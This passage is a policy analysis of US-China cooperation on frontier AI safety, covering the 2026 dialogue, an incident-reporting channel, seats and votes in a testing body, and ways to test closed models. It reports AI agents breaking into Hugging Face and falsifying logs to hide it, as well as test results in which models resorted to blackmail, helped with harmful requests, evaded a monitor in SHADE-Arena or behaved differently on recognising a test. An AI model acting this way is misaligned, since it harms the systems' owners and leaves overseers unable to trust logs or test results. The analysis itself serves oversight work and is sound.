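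On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he hoped the United States and China would use the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

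Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Xi still called at the meeting for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump wanted to expand cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, and the two leaders agreed to draw up a plan of action for the whole relationship, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*.

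The next day Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover far more than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but the evidence for it is thin. According to VOA, the American international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included it. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The site also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

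The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese UDN report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which described online and in-person preparations to settle the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or who attended.

### What each government objects to

American officials mainly fear losing their lead. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" that AI posed to the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump has argued that more regulation at home could let China overtake the United States. At Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. VOA reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". His position leaves room for governments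 to warn each other, but very little for an international body that could order an American company to stop.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. Chan still thought an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his view that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

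That belief also explains why a joint slowdown looks unattractive from Beijing, since China would be agreeing to stay behind if both countries stopped now. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on selling China advanced chips. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

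Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, reads the ministry's reply more narrowly. He told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to how the proposal described China and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. But he expects Beijing to judge the competitive effects of any safety proposal that is also meant to preserve the American lead. Beijing's suspicion would be reasonable, since Amodei openly argues for both safety and an American lead in his essay. An international body could avoid some of that suspicion by keeping its testing rules separate from chip policy, though it could not make the American government do the same.

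China has objected to exclusive groups since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using them to hold back other countries' AI development. The testing agreement reached at Bletchley a few weeks later, without China, was the kind of arrangement China had in mind, whatever the participants intended. China also accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

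A framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee nonetheless names several of the dangers that worry American researchers, including models that deceive their testers, escape from test environments or improve themselves. Zhao notes that this framework is only guidance. The binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and they let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. Amodei would instead put an independent evaluator inside a developer while it trains a model. The two approaches differ in who gets access and when. This makes a common testing standard harder to write, but both countries still have some interest in one.

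### The United Nations and a proposed organisation in Shanghai

China's preferred forum is the United Nations. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue with Washington marked a change of policy, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). He also called the dialogue an important path towards AI that benefits everyone (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China can therefore hold talks with the United States without giving up its case for a wider forum.

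The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals and are meant to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits each year. Its remit excludes military uses. The United States voted against the members' appointment in February 2026 but could not block it. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and others.

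China has separately proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. The organization is meant to help poorer countries develop and use AI and to coordinate rules. Interested countries would negotiate its membership and procedures.

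Neither UN body can make a company provide a model. The members of an organisation in Shanghai could in principle give it stronger powers, but those powers would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic unless the United States joined. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" makes that unlikely. The bilateral dialogue has only two members, but those two governments have authority over most frontier developers.

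### What the incident channel would carry

The channel would be most useful if AI agents operating from one country broke into computers in the other, and the second country's government could not tell whether someone had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, gives this example and says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, and that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also acted outside the intended limits of their tests. Since such accidents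 have involved both American and Chinese models, either country might need to send the first warning.

A useful first warning could be short. It would need to cover which systems the agents had reached and when, what task they had been given, and whether they were still running. Including the internet addresses they were using would also help the other side block them. None of this requires sharing model weights, and most of it reveals few trade secrets. A later explanation of how the agents escaped would be more sensitive, because it might teach someone to repeat the attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information properly.

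The governments also need to agree on what is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would probably trigger a warning. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold could produce many warnings about minor intrusions, but waiting for serious harm could delay a warning until after a hospital had shut down. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that both countries' leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

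Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. An agent's escape is a sudden event that one government can report to the other. The spread of weapons knowledge is harder to handle through a channel for reporting incidents, because people may not notice when a model first gives someone dangerous help.

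The larger difficulty is getting information from the companies. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese developers do not yet supply what an AI safety channel would need. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting and does not require them to tell a regulator.

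The Trump administration has created a "Super Intelligence Force", which is working on ways for companies to report breaches and cyberattacks. Lee and Hedlin note that it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding. They also doubt that the government could check many reports itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, has an annual budget of $15 million, while the UK's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from Britain.

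China's government has broad authority over companies and doesn't face the same political resistance to regulation as the US government, but it divides oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the people with that expertise work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. Lee and Hedlin therefore want Beijing to connect the agencies with these experts. Under their plan, the internet regulator would set the reporting rules, and technical bodies would develop and check the tests.

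Voluntary disclosure could fill part of the gap. The victims of an attack often notice it before the developer does, and a government that detects an intrusion could use the channel to ask where it came from. The other government could then telephone the company, but it would depend on the company's cooperation when a mistake might be most embarrassing or expensive. A willing company could also be wrong about what happened, especially if its agents had falsified the logs. A legal duty to report would not prevent such errors, although it would give the government a reason to investigate sooner.

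Open-weight models are harder still, because a developer such as Moonshot might not know about an attack involving someone else's copy of its model. Zhao also doubts that publishing weights alone counts as offering a public service under China's rules. Governments would need reports from the companies that run the copies, but some users run them on their own machines. Lee and Hedlin suggest controlling the release instead, and cite a proposal from the developer Z.ai and Concordia, an AI safety organisation, that sorts models into three groups. Developers could publish the weights of "green" models, release "yellow" ones in stages or offer them only through a controlled service, and hold back "red" ones pending review.

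Chinese negotiators appear to want firm reporting rules. Wallstreetcn's account of their aims includes deadlines, a list of required information and an agreed response when one side fails to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that his state could try out arrangements before the federal government does and build trust. A state can collect reports from its own companies, but only the federal government can decide what to send through a channel between governments.

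### The companies' place in the talks

Company leaders have been close to these negotiations but have had no announced role. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was present at the summits in Beijing and Washington, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were due to attend the state dinner for Xi. He Lifeng and Bessent led the September dialogue, and Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* mentions no role for companies. The incident channel would depend on information that developers have a duty to report, but developers would have no vote on how to use it.

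Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices comes closest to the work of an international testing body. Officials could, for example, compare how they look for signs that a model is hiding an ability, without giving each other access to any model. This could make later cooperation easier, because each side would understand the other's results. But the announced agreements do not let either government test the other's models.

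The incident channel would not require sharing model weights and would involve few trade secrets. Both presidents have endorsed it, yet two months later neither government had explained who would answer a call. American reluctance to regulate, divided authority in China and the lack of agreed definitions are more plausible reasons for that delay than fear of losing a model, which is the usual explanation for why the two governments cooperate so little.

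## Seats, votes and membership for rival developers

The dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 has two members and needs no voting rule. A body that tested both countries' models would have to decide who belongs to it, who represents each country and what a member can block.

Governments, state testing institutes, developers and independent experts all have a claim to a seat. Governments can give companies orders, but few of their officials know how to test a model. The testing institutes know how to do this but usually lack the power to give orders. Developers know their own models best, though they would also gain most from an easy test. Independent experts have no product to protect, but companies don't have to listen to them. A body could give seats to all four groups and votes to only one or two.

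The power to block decisions matters more than the number of seats. If a developer could block publication of a report on its own model, the test would be nearly worthless to everyone else. But a government that couldn't block anything might never join.

### Who sits together already

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a club of frontier developers. Its *Membership* page listed six members in mid-2025, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Applicants must show that they can develop frontier models or run them at scale. They must publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, publish their guidelines for handling those risks, and have a review process that can delay a release. They must also support outside safety research and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

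These conditions don't exclude Chinese companies, and the capability standard is fairly generous. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer eight months behind the leader would pass, because it only has to beat what the leader was selling a year ago. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by less than a year, so their developers could probably meet this condition.

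Chinese developers look unlikely to be admitted to the Forum, since representatives of the member companies make up its board and the developers' American competitors would presumably have to approve them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described this as joining forces to curb Chinese competitors. The companies had good reason to share information about fraudulent accounts, but an organisation that helps its members defend themselves against Chinese developers is badly placed to host a joint test with those developers.

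American and Chinese companies both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops open technical rules for how AI agents use tools and work with one another. OpenAI helped found both this body and the Frontier Model Forum, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Huawei as a "Gold" member, along with companies such as American Express and JPMorgan Chase. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, joined at the same level in October, when the foundation had more than 300 members. The foundation's work is meant for publication, so Huawei's place on the Entity List causes less trouble than it would in a body that handled secret test questions. Members also have a commercial reason to join, because they want their products to work with everyone else's, whereas a company gets no such benefit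 from having a foreign tester look for dangerous abilities in its model.

The Chinese developer Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, knew of only three companies that had done so by November 2024, all of them Western. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Neither document gives a company a vote in an international body or obliges it to submit a model to a foreign tester.

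The government testing bodies have their own network, which does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

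AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has since completed its first guide for outside testers, which covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and getting a model's best performance. Chinese testers can download and follow the guide but had no say in writing it. The American member, CAISI, openly wants influence over such work. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

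### How China could join the testers' network

Adan and colleagues wrote their proposals just before the network first met in November 2024, when it had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. They suggested three levels of membership. The table adds a separate channel between the US and Chinese governments, which would leave the network unchanged.

| Arrangement | Intended for | Rights | What China would get |
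|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established testing institute | A full vote, leadership of working groups and all shared resources | An equal say over common test methods |
| Associate member | Countries with newer efforts, or ones that core members hesitate to work with closely | A place in working groups and some shared resources, but no vote | A part in the technical work |
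| Observer | Research institutes, companies, other organisations and perhaps individuals | A part in particular projects, but no vote | Seats for Chinese scientists without their government |
| Separate channel | The two governments | Whatever both agree to | Direct talks with Washington, but no say in the network |

Adan and colleagues thought China might fit as an associate member, or that particular Chinese institutions and scientists might take part as observers. Britain did something similar at Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. Beijing could find associate membership hard to accept, because Singapore, which has no frontier developer, would have a vote and China would not.

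Observer status is easier to arrange than full membership. Adan and colleagues name two possible observers: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has built a widely used platform for testing models, and Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance. They also suggest working groups that end when a project does. For example, the Shanghai laboratory could join a six-month group to agree on how to score a test of hacking ability. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, without anyone having to expel a member.

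Even core members would not automatically get to test unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advise against arranging this access through the network, because sensitive details could reach rival countries or members with weak computer security. They think developers cooperate with the American and British institutes partly because those governments can pressure companies in their own countries, which the network cannot. China's level of membership would therefore affect its influence over test methods much more than its access to American models.

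### Who would speak for each government

When Adan and colleagues wrote, China had no national testing institute to invite. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the institutes elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. The association does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

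Tsinghua University is at the centre of the association, which uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. The association could send well-qualified people to a meeting next month, but it could not promise that DeepSeek would provide a model.

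Asia Society argues that the US and Chinese governments both have an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test models are rarely the ones with the power to make decisions about them. As a result, neither country has one office that could both negotiate an agreement on testing and carry it out.

| Body | What it could bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | The government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models | Power to require a test or stop a release |
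| National Security Agency (US) | Classified knowledge of cyberattacks, and influence in Washington | An obvious place in early talks with China, because it is an intelligence agency |
| Energy Department (US) | Experience of testing frontier models in secret since April 2024 | Authority over AI in general |
| Treasury (US) | Leadership of the talks and access to the president | A large staff or a tradition of work on AI |
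| CnAISDA (China) | Experts with contacts in government and abroad | Formal authority to negotiate |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Power to demand security assessments from developers | A specialism in the risks of frontier models |
| Foreign ministry (China) | Experience of representing China in AI talks | Technical staff, and power over other ministries |
| Commerce ministry (China) | Control over export rules and a role in trade talks | The last word in sensitive cases |

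CAISI would be the natural counterpart for Chinese testers, but its position is weak. Asia Society recounts that the White House forced out its new head in April 2026, four days after he started, over his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its test reports while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI can hardly promise a foreign partner that it will publish joint findings if it needs permission to publish its own.

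The order also sets up a classified test to decide which models count as dangerous in cyber operations, and CAISI could not show that test to an international body. Asia Society expects the two countries to need at least one or two years to set up expert talks on testing, overseen by more senior officials. Each government could send a delegation from several agencies, with one vote per delegation. The Treasury might lead the American delegation while CAISI does the technical work, and China might pair a ministry with researchers from CnAISDA. The American agencies would then have to settle any disagreements before the vote.

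Misunderstandings about access would remain. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it. This is a reasonable scientific point, but according to Asia Society, people in Washington can easily hear it as a demand for American technology.

### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's leaders have changed how they talk about China more than once. Axios (2024) reported in July that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" to ensure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that it would support a world body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane took the IAEA as a model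 and suggested building the new body by connecting CAISI with other countries' safety institutes. Those institutes had been meeting since 2024, so the main new element of the proposal was China's membership.

Five weeks later, Altman and other executives met the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Lehane describing a forum for "the different democratic countries", which would seem to exclude China. He hoped common standards would also secure those countries' continued access to frontier models. This mattered to them because the American government had just cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

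Altman proposed a version of the plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted government representatives, independent technical experts and others to set standards and analyse risks impartially. The forum would also make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". China could in principle meet that condition, since it concerns conduct.

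The main inducement Altman offers is access to the technology. A country with no frontier developer might accept a good deal of inspection in return. China has several, so it would need a different reason to join, such as a real say over the rules. US leadership makes that harder to offer, at least if leadership means more than hosting the meetings. Access also depends on the US government, which showed in June that it could withdraw access whatever the developer had promised.

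The US government does not seem to want the leading role that OpenAI has offered it. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that competing countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator at the same meeting and wanted international work to concentrate on sharing good practice. Trump had also rejected global control of AI the day before, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. These objections might not rule out a body that only compared test methods, but they probably would rule out one that served as a "governance mechanism over the labs", as Altman put it.

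### Nuclear inspectors, aviation rules and satellites

Lehane and Altman both point to the IAEA. Lehane likes it because it includes China and sets global safety standards. Altman argues that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together, and the IAEA, set up in 1957, did its work while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. A board of 35 countries runs the agency between its annual conferences. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. No country has a veto, and the board takes most decisions by simple majority, though it needs a two-thirds majority to set the size of the budget.

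The IAEA is a good precedent for seating rivals on the same board, but a poor one for testing the leading developers. Its inspectors focus on countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have voluntarily opened some civilian sites, but their weapons programmes are not inspected. An AI agency built the same way would inspect every developer except the leading American and Chinese ones, whose models are the reason for creating it.

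Aviation rules, which Altman also cites, apply to the leading countries as well. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has a council of 36 countries that includes both the United States and China. The council needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, to adopt a standard. A country that does not follow the standard must tell the others how its rules differ. National authorities certify aircraft and airlines, and can refuse entry to airlines from countries with poor supervision. Manufacturers and airlines give advice but have no vote.

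The same division of work could suit AI. Governments would agree on what a test should cover, national institutes would run it, and each government could keep untested models off its own market. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) finds similar arrangements in finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. But governments would find it harder to trust one another's certificates for AI than for aircraft, which inspectors can examine directly. SiliconANGLE notes that developers train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

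INTELSAT, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, tied votes to investment. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat held about 61 per cent of both. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 linked each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. An important decision passed if it had either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three of the board's members, whatever their shares. A member with 40 per cent could therefore block a decision only if at least three other board members also withheld their support.

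An AI body could weight votes by money or compute, though the result might be very lopsided. If votes were allocated using the chip figures that Abecassis and colleagues give for the United States, China and the rest of the G7, the United States would have about 78 per cent and China 17 per cent. A 40 per cent cap would narrow the gap, but the United States would still have a far larger vote than China.

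INTELSAT also started with an American lead of several years, and it gave other countries a service that most could not have built themselves. The Soviet Union stayed out and formed a rival organisation, Intersputnik. This history supports Altman's idea of offering access in return for following rules, at least for countries that are well behind, but it gives less reason to expect that the offer would attract a rival that can build its own systems.

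### A vote among ten members

Suppose American developers hold four of a testing body's ten seats, Chinese developers hold three, and members from other countries hold three. If each group votes together, the number of votes needed to pass a proposal determines who can block it.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Can the four Americans block alone? | Can the three Chinese block alone? | Can the three others block alone? |
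|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | No | No | No |
| 7 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With seven votes needed, the Americans and the three other members can pass a rule over China's objection. The Chinese and the other members have only six votes, so they cannot outvote the Americans. China would have little reason to accept this. Raising the requirement to eight gives both sides a veto, but also lets the three other members block anything the two powers agree on. Lowering it to six gives neither side a veto, but the Americans could then lose a vote about their own models.

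The members of each group might not vote together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another. Because a rule needs seven votes, one American developer could join the Chinese and the others to pass a rule that the other three American developers opposed. The US government would probably not leave a question of national security to such a vote. This is a practical reason to give the votes to governments and let companies advise.

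A body can also reduce the damage from vetoes by voting on fewer things. It might require eight votes to change its rules but run every scheduled test unless eight members vote to stop it. Neither the Chinese nor the American members could then block a test of a model from their own country, such as DeepSeek's or OpenAI's. Even together they would have only seven votes and would need another from a third country. Each developer would have to agree to the schedule when it joined, since the body could not run the tests without access to the models.

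The World Trade Organization has a stronger rule of this kind. Its members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing judges to its appeals body requires everyone's consent, and the United States blocked appointments until, in late 2019, the body had too few judges to hear appeals. An AI testing body would have to protect its budget and the appointment of its testers as carefully as the tests themselves.

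### The arguments over seating China

One objection is that a seat would let Beijing look responsible without changing much at home. This has some support from Singer and colleagues, who think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in international discussions. In mid-2025 they saw no sign that the association had led to rigorous safety tests of Chinese frontier models. However, another seat would add little prestige, because China already has seats at the IAEA and in the UN's own AI talks. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that all 193 UN members took part in the Geneva dialogue of July 2026. A seat might strengthen the Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophic risks, since Singer and colleagues expect the association to matter mainly through the influence it gives such people.

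The danger of leaks depends on what members receive. Adan and colleagues would be cautious about sharing details of a model's architecture, or new methods for getting the most out of a model in a test, because a rival could use them to improve its own systems. They see very little risk in sharing testing software, definitions of an incident or lists of what to test for. Members could therefore vote on a test method without seeing one another's results. The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict access to files, but not to refuse China a seat.

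Companies could also use their seats to make the tests easy. Adan and colleagues would admit them only as observers and keep them out of discussions about the network's priorities. Brookings wants governments to oversee the whole process and civil society to take part. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already face criticism that the regulation they support could favour the leading laboratories. A joint body might be harder to capture than a purely American one, because Chinese and American developers would each have a reason to complain if a test favoured the other, although all of them would benefit from a test that everybody passed.

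Deadlock is a harder objection to answer, because the United States and China disagree about export controls, chips and how much power any international body should have, and either could hold up a decision on testing to win concessions on another issue. Leaving China out would make meetings quicker and agreement more likely, at least among countries that already share intelligence.

The resulting rules would not apply to Chinese developers. Members could download and test China's open-weight models, but only after release, when nobody can recall them. If China closed its best models, outside testers could lose even that access. American companies could fairly complain if they had to wait for test results while Chinese competitors did not. China could also take its testing methods to the organisation it has proposed in Shanghai, much as the Soviet Union formed Intersputnik. Developers that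 sell in many countries might then face two sets of tests whose results nobody could compare.

A body that starts without China could still admit it later. China joined INTELSAT in 1977, the IAEA in 1984 and the Financial Action Task Force in 2007, long after other countries had written the rules. But the shortest of those waits was 13 years, and China was far behind the leaders in satellite technology in 1964 and in nuclear power in 1957. It is now one of the two leading countries in AI, so the other members would have less to offer it, and a long wait would be riskier for them.

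## Testing a model that stays with its developer

A joint body's testers would need a way to examine a closed model without taking its weights, whatever voting rule the body adopted. There are five ways to do this, each of which would leave the tester relying on the developer for something. The testers could send the model questions over the internet, or give the developer a test to run on itself. Rival developers could test each other's models. The developer and the testers could load the model and the test questions into a secure enclave, or the developer could let outside evaluators work in its own offices.

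### Through an interface

In most outside testing, the model stays on the developer's servers and the testers send prompts from their own computers. OpenAI says that outsiders have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4.

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access of this kind to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently with its safeguards removed. It could also read the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. METR began to measure how long a software task the model could handle, but warned that the result depended heavily on its own judgements about the runs. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, so readers can't tell whether those staff changed anything important.

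Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. It reported in September that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach victims through software they install from somebody else. The Next Web reported that this happened in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This valuable finding did not require access to the model's weights.

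The developer can still read the testers' questions and decide which version of the model they test and when. It could even connect them to a safer model than the one it plans to sell. This problem affects every kind of remote test.

### Shared tests that developers run on themselves

An international body could write one test, send it to every developer and collect the scores. No outsider would access a model or read its answers, so developers would have little reason to refuse. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, consider publishing tests a more scalable way for companies to help one another than testing each other's models directly. Their employer, Anthropic, has released several tests, including SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a second model noticing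 the harmful one.

The weakness is that the developer evaluates its own model. Trask and colleagues cite research on a frontier developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the top scorer. If the versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best would have scored, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, so the published score would have overstated the model's quality.

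The test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Another study that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence of this in about half of the 31 models it covered. This can happen by accident when a company collects text on a huge scale and picks up a published test.

A joint body could reduce both problems by sending new questions each time, setting a short deadline and requiring the complete logs. But it would still have to trust the developer to run the right model and send the real logs. Self-run tests are a cheap way for an honest company to find its own mistakes, but they would do little to reassure a rival government.

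### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models this way in June and early July 2025. Each ran its in-house safety tests through the other's ordinary developer API, and both relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered. They showed each other the results in advance to catch misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

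Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In its largest test, a version of Claude played the user, invented a situation and tried to draw the OpenAI model into bad behaviour. A second Claude model scored each conversation. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making drugs. Testers usually only had to ask, though they sometimes needed a weak excuse or a second attempt. On most of the tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 resorted to it 9 per cent of the time and o4-mini 1 per cent.

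OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often but invented more facts.

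The exercise was useful because each company had designed its tests around its own models' faults and could now run them on another company's models. OpenAI had not focused on some of the behaviour that Anthropic looked for, such as models reporting their users to the authorities or the press. But Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using them in about 6 per cent of conversations, which spoiled some results. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, which did not work with its software, and any test that required access to a model's private reasoning.

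Both companies warned against comparing the numbers closely. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought common software would help, and suggested government institutes could provide it.

Each company stood to gain if the other's model looked bad, but each also knew that the other would soon publish a report on its models in return. That probably encouraged fairness, though it could also have encouraged politeness. The published reports were candid enough to suggest that the companies did not go easy on each other. The reports covered only models already on sale, so neither company had to show a competitor a model it was about to release.

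### What questions and answers miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it, and read about how the developer built it. The argument has become stronger since then, because models have become better at recognising tests and companies now use models more heavily before releasing them.

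A tester who can only ask a model questions would miss abilities that appear only after retraining. A model that fails a task in all 100 attempts may still learn it from a few hundred worked examples. This gap matters most if the developer sells retraining as a service or someone steals the weights. If nobody outside the company can retrain the model, its present behaviour is a better guide to what customers can do with it.

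A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they secretly work against their developers, has studied this with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises the finding that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. Testers can make a scenario more realistic, but if they see only the model's answers, they have no good way of knowing whether it believed the scenario was real.

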